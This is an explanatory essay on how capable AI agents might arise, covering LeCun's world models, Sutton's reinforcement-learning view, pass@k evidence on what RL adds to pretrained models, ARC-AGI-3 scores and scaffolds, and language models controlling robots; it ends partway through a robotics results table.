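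AMI has said little about its progress. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president of world models and a co-author of V-JEPA 2, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

During the year, LeCun published LeWorldModel with researchers at Meta and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, so it isn't clearly the company's own result. French Tech Journal describes it as a JEPA with about 15 million parameters that learns directly from pixels and plans 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported the JEPA training target but found current models brittle. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*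 that LeCun and Randall Balestriero argued in October that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

This research covers only components, and a program that passes the answerer's test would need much more. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, calls today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". If he is right, LeCun's approach might still work, but it has a lot of catching up to do to produce the first such program.

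### Who decides what counts as success

The original question asked whether the first capable agent would come from training by reward or from a language model. V-JEPA 2's robot controller came from neither, since the system never received a reward and no text went into the part that moved the arm. It learned only to predict, and it behaves as an agent because someone attached a planner and gave it a goal. LeCun does agree with the answerer that the first capable agent would need far better models of the world.

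The planner still has to rank outcomes, and it uses the energy formula for this much as it would use a reward. If we call $-\mathcal{E}$ a reward, the planner chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. Sutton's agent could use its transition model in the same way.

A planner can use a new goal picture at once, while a reward works by changing the policy's weights during training. But someone still has to specify the goal well. Suppose the goal picture showed a confirmation page for the train to Venice. A page for the same train at 179 euros would look almost identical to one at 79 euros, so the planner might accept either. A developer would need a cost function that checks the date and the price, and the same check would supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

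Longer tasks also need a way to judge whether an intermediate state is promising. Sutton's design uses a value function for this, and in the robot experiments people did it by choosing the intermediate pictures. Assran and colleagues suggest speeding up their planner by training a policy inside the world model's predictions. Training that policy to lower the energy by trial and error would be reinforcement learning in a simulated world.

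LeCun and Sutton therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both want an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions, and both expect most learning to come from prediction. The main difference is that Sutton's agent learns from its own stream of actions, while LeCun's learns mostly by watching and needs relatively little practice.

### Any sufficiently general agent has a world model

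LeCun has said he can't imagine a real agent that can't predict what its actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim that applies however the agent was trained.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states. Each action has a fixed probability $p$ of leading from one particular state to another. The agent can see the whole state, has at least two actions available, and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal made up of steps to complete in order, possibly with alternatives, and the largest number of steps in a row is the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If its policy is also deterministic, one can calculate an estimate $\hat p$ of each such probability from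 the policy alone, and the error satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a click on "continue" brings up the payment form 90% of the time. If an agent handles goals of depth 101 at least half as well as the best possible agent, its choices reveal that probability to within 6 percentage points. For goals of depth 11, the margin is 19 points.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose we give it a goal that it can meet either by pressing A and then seeing the form appear on at most $k$ of 100 clicks, or by pressing B and then seeing it appear on more than $k$. A capable agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. As we raise $k$, it will switch from B to A at about 90, so we can infer the probability without looking inside the network. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which is why there is a margin of error.

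The argument applies only to agents that pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next state while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The world model recovered from the agents still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle goals with more steps.

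A real railway site doesn't meet the assumptions, because its prices change, much of its state is hidden, and a customer can't always undo a purchase. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to hidden states and to agents that choose partly at random, and reduced the range of goals the agent must handle. But the extended result still requires a finite, unchanging environment in which every state remains reachable.

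The theorem supports LeCun's view that a general agent needs a world model. But it weakens the case that engineers have to build one in separately, because any sufficiently general agent will contain one, even if it came from reward training or a language model. Richens and colleagues instead think that since learning a world model is unavoidable, it makes sense to learn one directly. Their proof doesn't show which method would be quickest, that an agent uses its world model to plan, or that any existing language model is general enough for the theorem to apply.

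Tests of language models fit this picture. "Emergent World Representations" describes a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose internal activity came to represent the board. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes another network that gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York, though its internal map contained impossible routes. It did badly when researchers asked for detours. The network was accurate on a narrow task, but more general ability would have required a better map.

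### A language model trained to predict software

Sutton told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Alibaba's Qwen team tested a similar claim in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026). They trained language models to predict the environment's reply from a record of an agent's work, including its latest action. This is roughly the reverse of what Chang and colleagues at Amazon did when they trained their model to write tool calls but not the replies.

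The model was trained on more than 10 million records from seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web searches and phone apps. It first learned to predict each environment's replies token by token, then learned from about 7,000 worked examples to reason before predicting. Finally, it was trained with RL. Most of the reward came from another language model that compared each prediction with the real reply.

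On a test of 2,170 such predictions, the larger Qwen model scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 without this training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which didn't have this training, scored 58.3. A judge rated the predictions on qualities such as accuracy and consistency, so the scores aren't the percentage of replies predicted correctly. Scores were highest for software engineering, at 68.5, and lowest for web search, at 37.8, where the content keeps changing and a model can't tell from the query what the pages contain.

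In another experiment, the team took a smaller model without world-model training and used RL to train it only on command-line records. Its predictions also improved in three environments that were absent from this training:

| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Command line (used in training) | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

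The Qwen team takes this as evidence that the model learned general facts about how environments respond. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn how search engines behave from command-line records. RL may instead have taught the model to better use what it already knew. That would be at least as much of a problem for Sutton's view, because the knowledge would have come from earlier training, mostly on text.

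The predictions were also good enough to train agents. The team used the larger model to simulate 4,000 environments of a kind missing from its training, and an agent that practised in them improved from 47.9 to 55.0 on one test of everyday computer work. When an ordinary Qwen model simulated the environments instead, the agent didn't improve on that test. In a separate web search experiment, an agent trained in simulations designed to expose its weaknesses scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained on a live search engine.

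For software, these results refute the claim that language models can't predict what will happen. The correct answers came from real environments, so the model was learning the consequences of actions instead of what a person would say about them. Sutton can fairly reply that this took millions of records of agents acting, and that the environments produced text. GPT-5.4's score weakens the objection about training data, though its developers had probably trained it on agents' work too. The objection about text still holds for a robot, which has to predict how a cup will move in its gripper. Sutton also wants an agent to learn whenever its predictions turn out wrong, but the Qwen model compares its predictions with real outcomes only during training.

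## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

In nahoj's scenario, a language model already has human-level ability and a prompt is enough to bring it out. People who study training disagree about how much of a trained agent's ability was there before RL. Some think RL mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, pretraining limits what any agent built from a language model can do, and Sutton's worry about relying on human data is serious. Others think RL can teach a model things it couldn't do at all, which would make the language model mainly a convenient starting point.

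### One attempt or 256

Researchers usually investigate this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a developer tests a model on ten booking jobs. It succeeds at each of six jobs 5% of the time and never succeeds at the other four, so pass@1 is 3%. In 256 attempts at each job, it will almost certainly complete each of the six at least once, so pass@256 is 60%. RL then raises its success rate on each of the six to 90% and leaves the other four at zero. Pass@1 rises 18-fold to 54%, but pass@256 stays at 60% because the model still can't do any job it couldn't do before.

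A rise in pass@256 would be evidence of new ability, but only in a practical sense. A language model gives every possible text some probability, and nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero by sampling. The dispute is therefore about which solutions a model can reach in a feasible number of attempts.

### Base models that catch up

The dispute grew after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that went from pretraining to RL without being trained on worked examples in between. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but R1-Zero started with what its base model had learned from text. Many people believed that this kind of RL led models to discover new ways of reasoning, such as checking their own work.

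Other teams soon applied the recipe to open models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) shows that RL's effect on reasoning depended on the base model. Two of the larger Qwen models already reasoned step by step, and RL changed this very little. After RL, small Qwen models set subgoals four to five times as often, and Mistral 24B started to check solutions by substituting them back into the original expression.

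Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with the models they came from. In mathematics they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they also tested programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on:

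| Steps of RL | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

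Guessing is a poor explanation for the base models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. Programming problems are also hard to solve by guessing, since a program has to pass every test.

Han and colleagues blamed the weakness of pretrained agents in Go partly on the penalty for leaving the imitated policy. That can't explain the results in the table, because Yue and colleagues had removed the penalty. When they added a small one, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell substantially. A more likely explanation is that RL can reinforce only the solutions a model finds during training. Common solutions become more common, and some rare ones disappear. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model improved results at every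 number of attempts.

### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, was partly an answer to this pessimism. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles that the starting model had failed every time. They also took steps to keep the model trying different solutions, such as periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one. They reported that RL had extended the model's abilities, especially where it had been weak.

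*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts at a puzzle. In a hard version of graph colouring, the model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but within 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. In three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model still did better at the largest number of attempts. In a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model's success rate was 28% on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40% of the puzzles and the trained model 30%.

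Out of about 3,400 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model could solve. The 48 support the claim that RL can extend what a model can do, although the model could solve fewer questions overall. The losses are less serious than they look, because a solution that turns up once in several thousand attempts is of little use. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, so it wasn't a plain base model.

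### Combining known skills

A model might gain a new ability by combining skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model to predict what various functions do to a string of letters, then trained it with RL on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than any in its RL training. It also did better on a different task, provided it already had the basic skills for that task. Neither next-token training on the same data nor RL on single functions produced these gains. Yuan and colleagues object that the evidence from pass@k holds only for tasks that the base model already does well, which leave little room for RL to add anything.

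Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows what this kind of learning depends on. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, which turns 82134 into 12134. Each problem requires two to four operations, with both kinds included. Qu gave copies of three small models different lessons before identical RL. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems:

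| What the model learned before RL | 1 attempt, before → after RL | 64 attempts, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, and 100 examples of combining them | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, and 300 examples of combining them | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

In the second row, the model could carry out each operation almost perfectly but learned nothing from RL, because it never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. In the third row, RL more than doubled the share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts, so RL did more than make familiar solutions more reliable.

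RL can work even when the pretrained model solves very few of the training problems. Gemma-3-1B also learned the two operations separately. Before RL, it solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and none of the test problems. After RL, it solved 48% of the test problems at the first attempt.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar failure in chains of algebra problems, where RL taught a model to handle longer chains only if the model had already seen some short ones. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' result. Only correct answers earned their model a reward, so it must have solved some two-function problems during RL.

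This implies that developers should reward agents for whole tasks as well as separate skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of insertions and deletions. Practice on single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences, while practice on sequences improved both. A pilot study of tool calling gave similar results. A model that has practised only choosing dates and filling in passenger names may therefore fail to book a train.

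### What pretraining has to supply

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial language model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell what RL added to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter model on artificial word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. They then trained it with RL on problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

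On problems of the same lengths as those the model had seen in pretraining, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the model practiced on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or too hard. Yue and colleagues tested models on subjects that pretraining covers well, while Yuan and colleagues used an artificial task, so each group could be right about the case it studied.

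The same researchers tested whether RL could transfer a skill to a new setting. Their model trained on long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, but only on two-operation problems in another, such as a school. RL could teach the model to solve 20-operation problems in the second setting if that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it made up 0.1% or was absent.

A better score in pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will learn well from RL. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why with a measure called the coverage profile:

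$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi$ produces good responses $y$ to prompts $x$, and $\hat\pi$ is the pretrained model. The profile is the share of these responses that $\hat\pi$ is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than $\pi$ is, so a lower value is better. Foster and colleagues' coverage coefficient instead depends on the single worst-covered response.

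Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of booking, each with one right response. Model A gives the right response a probability of 5% for every kind. Model B gives it 50% for nine kinds and one in a billion for the tenth.

| | Average prediction loss | Share of bookings badly covered ($N=256$) | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 0% | almost 100% |
| Model B | 2.7 | 10% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss because it does so well on the nine common kinds, but RL would have almost no chance of teaching it the tenth. In a small experiment on finding paths through graphs, Chen, Huang and colleagues saw the average loss keep falling while coverage sometimes got worse.

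They proved that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N, a method that draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". They also proved that, if the model can represent the data well, next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage without directly optimizing for it, even for long responses. This is another reason to think that pretraining on text prepares a model well for RL.

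Developers can also improve poor coverage directly. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems and then used ordinary RL. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5. A few dozen examples can therefore raise the limit that Yue and colleagues found, so it is not a fixed property of pretrained models.

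### From answers to actions

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles, where a model writes one answer and stops. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead studied agents that act over many steps. They used Llama 3.1 8B in four text environments: WebShop (an online shop), ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (laboratory experiments) and Sokoban (pushing a box across a grid).

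At first the model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. Just 20 steps of RL raised its success rate in WebShop to 34%, but in SciWorld the rate stayed near zero even after extensive RL. The researchers then trained the model to imitate expert demonstrations, which raised its SciWorld success rate to 18%, and RL then raised it to about 38%. Language pretraining alone evidently didn't prepare the model well enough for RL to work in SciWorld.

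They also measured whether skill in one environment carried over to the others. Starting from the model that had seen demonstrations, they applied RL in one environment at a time:

| Environment used for RL | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
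| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

The agent improved greatly in the environments where it practised and got worse in all others, even similar ones. SciWorld involves handling objects much as ALFWorld does, but practice in ALFWorld lowered the agent's performance in SciWorld more than practice in Sokoban did. Performance elsewhere tended to fall least when the practice environment had long descriptions and required long plans.

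Adding irrelevant details to the descriptions during training, such as the colour of a wall, reduced the damage. An agent trained this way in WebShop scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, slightly above its score before training. The experiment trained one small model in one environment at a time, while developers such as Amazon's team train on several kinds of task. It is therefore good evidence that training on a narrow range of tasks doesn't produce a general agent, but much weaker evidence about training on a broad range.

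RL can also reward habits that are useful in many environments. In *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a team at Alibaba gave a model a series of tasks in the same environment and let it write itself a note after each one. The reward for a note depended on how well the model did on later tasks. In one game, the model has to cross a frozen lake using four buttons, without knowing which direction each button moves it. Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from about 18% to 45% when it had no notes, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth task in a series. Experience of the earlier tasks added about 10 percentage points before training and about 31 afterwards. Some of this improvement carried over to other kinds of environment.

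### What more computing power buys

Outsiders don't know how the leading laboratories divide their computing power between pretraining and RL, but small experiments give some idea of what each is good for.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided a fixed compute budget between RL and mid-training, a stage that continues next-token prediction on data closer to the tasks used in RL. RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate its own attempts. By their estimate, RL on one problem with six attempts uses as much compute as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens. Spending a fifth of the budget on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems slightly longer than those in pretraining. For the longest problems, spending four fifths on RL worked better, and a mixture beat RL alone by 10.8%. Their results suggest that RL should get a larger share of the budget, but not all of it, when a developer wants an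 agent to go well beyond its examples.

Longer RL training doesn't always improve a model by the same amount. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, tripling the training from 150 steps to 450 raised the success rate by 16 percentage points on the math problems used in training, but by only 3 on new ones. When Liu and colleagues doubled the training of an agent that plays Sokoban, from 150 steps to 300, its success rate on new puzzles rose from about 48% to 80%. One reason may be that the Sokoban agent had much more left to learn, whereas the math model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics before RL began.

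### Whether an agent needs reward training

In mathematics, a person can ask a model for 256 solutions, run a checker and keep one that works. This method, called best-of-N, can make a base model competent without changing its weights, so RL isn't strictly necessary for every kind of task. RL is much harder to do without when mistakes have serious consequences. An agent asked to buy one ticket to Venice, for example, can't make 256 purchases and keep the correct one. Even if RL only made an agent reliable and added no new ability, the agent would need that reliability to get around in the world.

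Imitation can also make an agent more reliable. The demonstrations in SciWorld raised an agent's success rate from almost zero to 18% before it received any reward there, and a model can copy solutions from a stronger one. But if the examples come from an agent trained with RL, then RL still contributed to the ability. Human demonstrations avoid this, but people have recorded few complete examples of the long plans that the answerer's test involves.

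RL also needs a suitable starting point, except where early success is easy, as it is in Go. Some of Qu's models and the SciWorld agent started from language models but had no early successes, and they failed to learn. A few examples were enough for them to start learning. This counts against the view that the first capable agent must learn from reward alone, and it makes a combination of pretraining, examples and RL the most likely route.

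The results also lend some support to nahoj, because base models often contain solutions that they rarely produce. But pass@256 counts a problem as solved if checking 256 attempts turns up one correct answer, while a user who asks for an agent gets an ordinary attempt. For nahoj's scenario to work, a prompt would have to make the good attempts common, which developers currently use RL to do.

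## Results in computer work, unfamiliar games and robots

Systems built from language models can now do much of a researcher's routine computer work and win games they have never seen. They still control robots badly unless another network handles the movement. Developers trained all the commercial models behind these results with reinforcement learning after pretraining, so even tests that only prompt these models are weak evidence about nahoj's scenario.

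### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them without any human help. The agents run on language models that OpenAI has also trained to reason and to call tools. The latest estimates appeared in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them:

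| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work mattered even more than its length. From August to mid-October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. A task counts against the agent even if it did most of the work and a researcher stepped in once, so TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in calling the other 75% of these coding tasks failures.

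These figures bear on the earlier argument about small errors over many steps. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong in every hour and could never recover, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. An agent that completes 46% of the shorter tasks would complete about 21% of the longer ones, but the real figure is 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the real figure was 13%. Perhaps the agents often notice and repair their mistakes. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when it looks easy for its length. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they assign to agents since March, so some of the improvement may not be a gain in ability.

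The difference between types of task is harder to explain. The agents do much worse at serving code than at monitoring, even though a program can test serving code automatically, which should make it well suited to reward training. Checkable results are evidently not enough to make an agent reliable.

OpenAI's figures are good evidence that a pretrained model with later reward training can become quite capable at computer work. Karpathy's attempt to train a web agent from random weights never came close to doing such tasks. But OpenAI's figures don't show how much each stage of training contributed, and they cover tasks that people chose and set up.

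### Games without instructions

Research work resembles a great deal of text on the internet, so the agents could be only repeating what they have read. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether they are. It is a collection of small turn-based games published by ARC Prize, a foundation that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. The agent receives a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out by playing what the cells represent, what the actions do and how to win.

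The score compares the number of actions an agent uses on each level with a baseline from people who were also playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

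StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of the company Tufa Labs, won ARC Prize's preview contest in the summer of 2025. It was a small image-processing network that learned during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and then tried those actions more often. It scored 12.58%, ahead of the agents built on language models. The result modestly supports Sutton's position, since a network trained only on its own experience beat models trained on a large part of the internet. The support is modest because the network learned which actions changed the screen, but still needed luck to find the ones that won.

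Language models at first did no better on the full set of games, which ARC Prize released in March 2026. The best verified score at launch was 0.51%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Two models tested soon afterwards did slightly worse: ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. Scores then rose very quickly. All of the results below are on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

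| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The figures for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A November report had put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

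### What the adapted setup changes

The two setups use the same model with the same weights. They differ in what the scaffold lets the model remember.

A current model usually reasons at length in private before it chooses an action. When OpenAI examined the standard setup in July, it found that the scaffold discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could see its past actions and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work that out again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

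The adapted setup keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it condenses the model's earlier work into a summary (compaction). On the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. In the standard setup, which let the model carry forward notes of its own choosing, letting it reason longer before each move raised its score from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, the score stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range. The extra reasoning at each move seems to have partly made up for the reasoning the model had lost in the standard setup.

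Which score is fairer is debatable. ARC Prize uses a generic setup to compare companies on equal terms and to make a model's weaknesses easy to see. OpenAI replies that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, and sells them that way. The adapted score is more relevant to what kind of system can act in the world, because anyone who wanted a capable agent would let it keep its plans. But OpenAI's reply also implies that the adapted setup reproduces the conditions in which the model had already learned to act, so the higher score is partly a result of that training.

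### More elaborate scaffolds

Other teams got even larger gains by changing only the scaffold. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model decides which parts of the grid are objects, then writes the rules of the game as a program. Schema checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and the model revises the program when they are wrong. The model then plans its moves inside the program before making them in the game.

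With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% in the standard setup. Zeng and colleagues reran any game scoring below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. This slightly inflates the gain but can't account for most of the 82 points. NVIDIA (2026) similarly reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

nahoj had imagined human-level ability lying unused in a language model until somebody gave it the right instructions. These results are the nearest thing to a demonstration of that. In July the same weights could look hopeless or nearly perfect depending on the program around them, and a low score for a prompted agent is clearly weak evidence about what the model can do. The demonstration is still incomplete, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had both been through reward training, and a random user would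 be unlikely to write something like Schema.

The results also support LeCun's view of what an agent needs. Schema separates a model of the world from a planner that searches it, much as he recommends. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do something similar without such a scaffold, turning each game into a set of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track its state. But a language model wrote these world models in code after a few minutes of play, and nobody had to train a separate network to predict the games. That counts against LeCun's view of how an agent should get its world model.

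The annual contest, in which entries must run offline on limited hardware, gives a more open view of how such agents work. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that another entry, which ran on the open language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents tested their guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, and recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Frieder trained no weights on the test games and used no learned method of exploration, which makes the entry almost the opposite of StochasticGoose. However, one selected submission switched after six hours to weights that had received further reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single one.

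StochasticGoose's lead therefore lasted less than a year. The preview used only a few games, so StochasticGoose's 12.58% isn't directly comparable with later scores, but the gap is now too wide for that to matter much. Researchers still use small networks without pretraining. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, an older set of static puzzles. The best entry on that contest's private puzzles scored 91.25%.

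What the games leave out is time pressure and lasting damage. A turn-based game waits while the model thinks, and a wrong move usually costs only a few extra actions. (The model also learns each game in its notes, and whether that can replace learning in the weights is a separate dispute.)

### Building with blocks

In March 2026, when language models were scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach at Princeton found a similar weakness in a test with simple physics. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, they tested agents that ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The test, BuilderBench, has more than 50 tasks in which an agent controls a simulated robot arm and builds a given structure out of cubes. The agents could issue commands such as "pick up this cube and put it there", and a conventional program moved the arm. The main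 agent had three attempts at each task and wrote itself a summary of what it had learned.

The agents built many easy structures, some with as many as nine cubes, but failed the hard ones, such as a T in which two cubes rest side by side on a third. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the middle of each upper cube lies directly above the edge of the lower one, and it slides off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners reach 2.8 cm from its centre, while its sides reach only 2 cm. Claude noted that the stack was unstable but never tried turning the base. It planned to put the first cube back in the same place and try to steady it with the second.

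In another task, the arm has to place two cubes in mid-air, one above the other, which it can do by gripping both at once. Claude guessed that there was an invisible platform under the target, even though a cube it had released there had already fallen to the ground.

Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents explore too little: the agents keep taking whichever action seems likely to solve the task immediately, and hardly ever try something just to see what happens. This is what one would expect from Sutton's account of language models. The article's title says that such agents must learn by interaction, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Ghugare and colleagues tested no agent that had practised building by reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether practice would have led to more exploration. They also point out that the agents worked mainly from lists of coordinates,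 which may be a poor way to reason about blocks.

The results are nine months old, too. ARC-AGI-3 also requires an agent to experiment before it understands the task, and language models' scores on it rose from almost nothing to the human baseline in about six months. Some of that improvement probably carried over to blocks.

### A chat model in charge of a robot

Moving a real body is harder than naming a cube. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, published by Anthropic, gave twelve language models control of several robots, mostly simulated. The models had no special training in robotics. What the researchers varied was the level at which the model gave its commands:

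| What the language model does | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the force of each motor | Four-legged robot | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but couldn't get it to stand up |
| Writes a Python program that controls the motors | Four-legged robot | The best models balanced it for nearly two seconds |
| Any of the low-level methods tried | Humanoid | No model ever got it to stand up from the floor |
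| Chooses each movement of the gripper | Arm with kitchen tasks | 0 to 5.5% of tasks completed |
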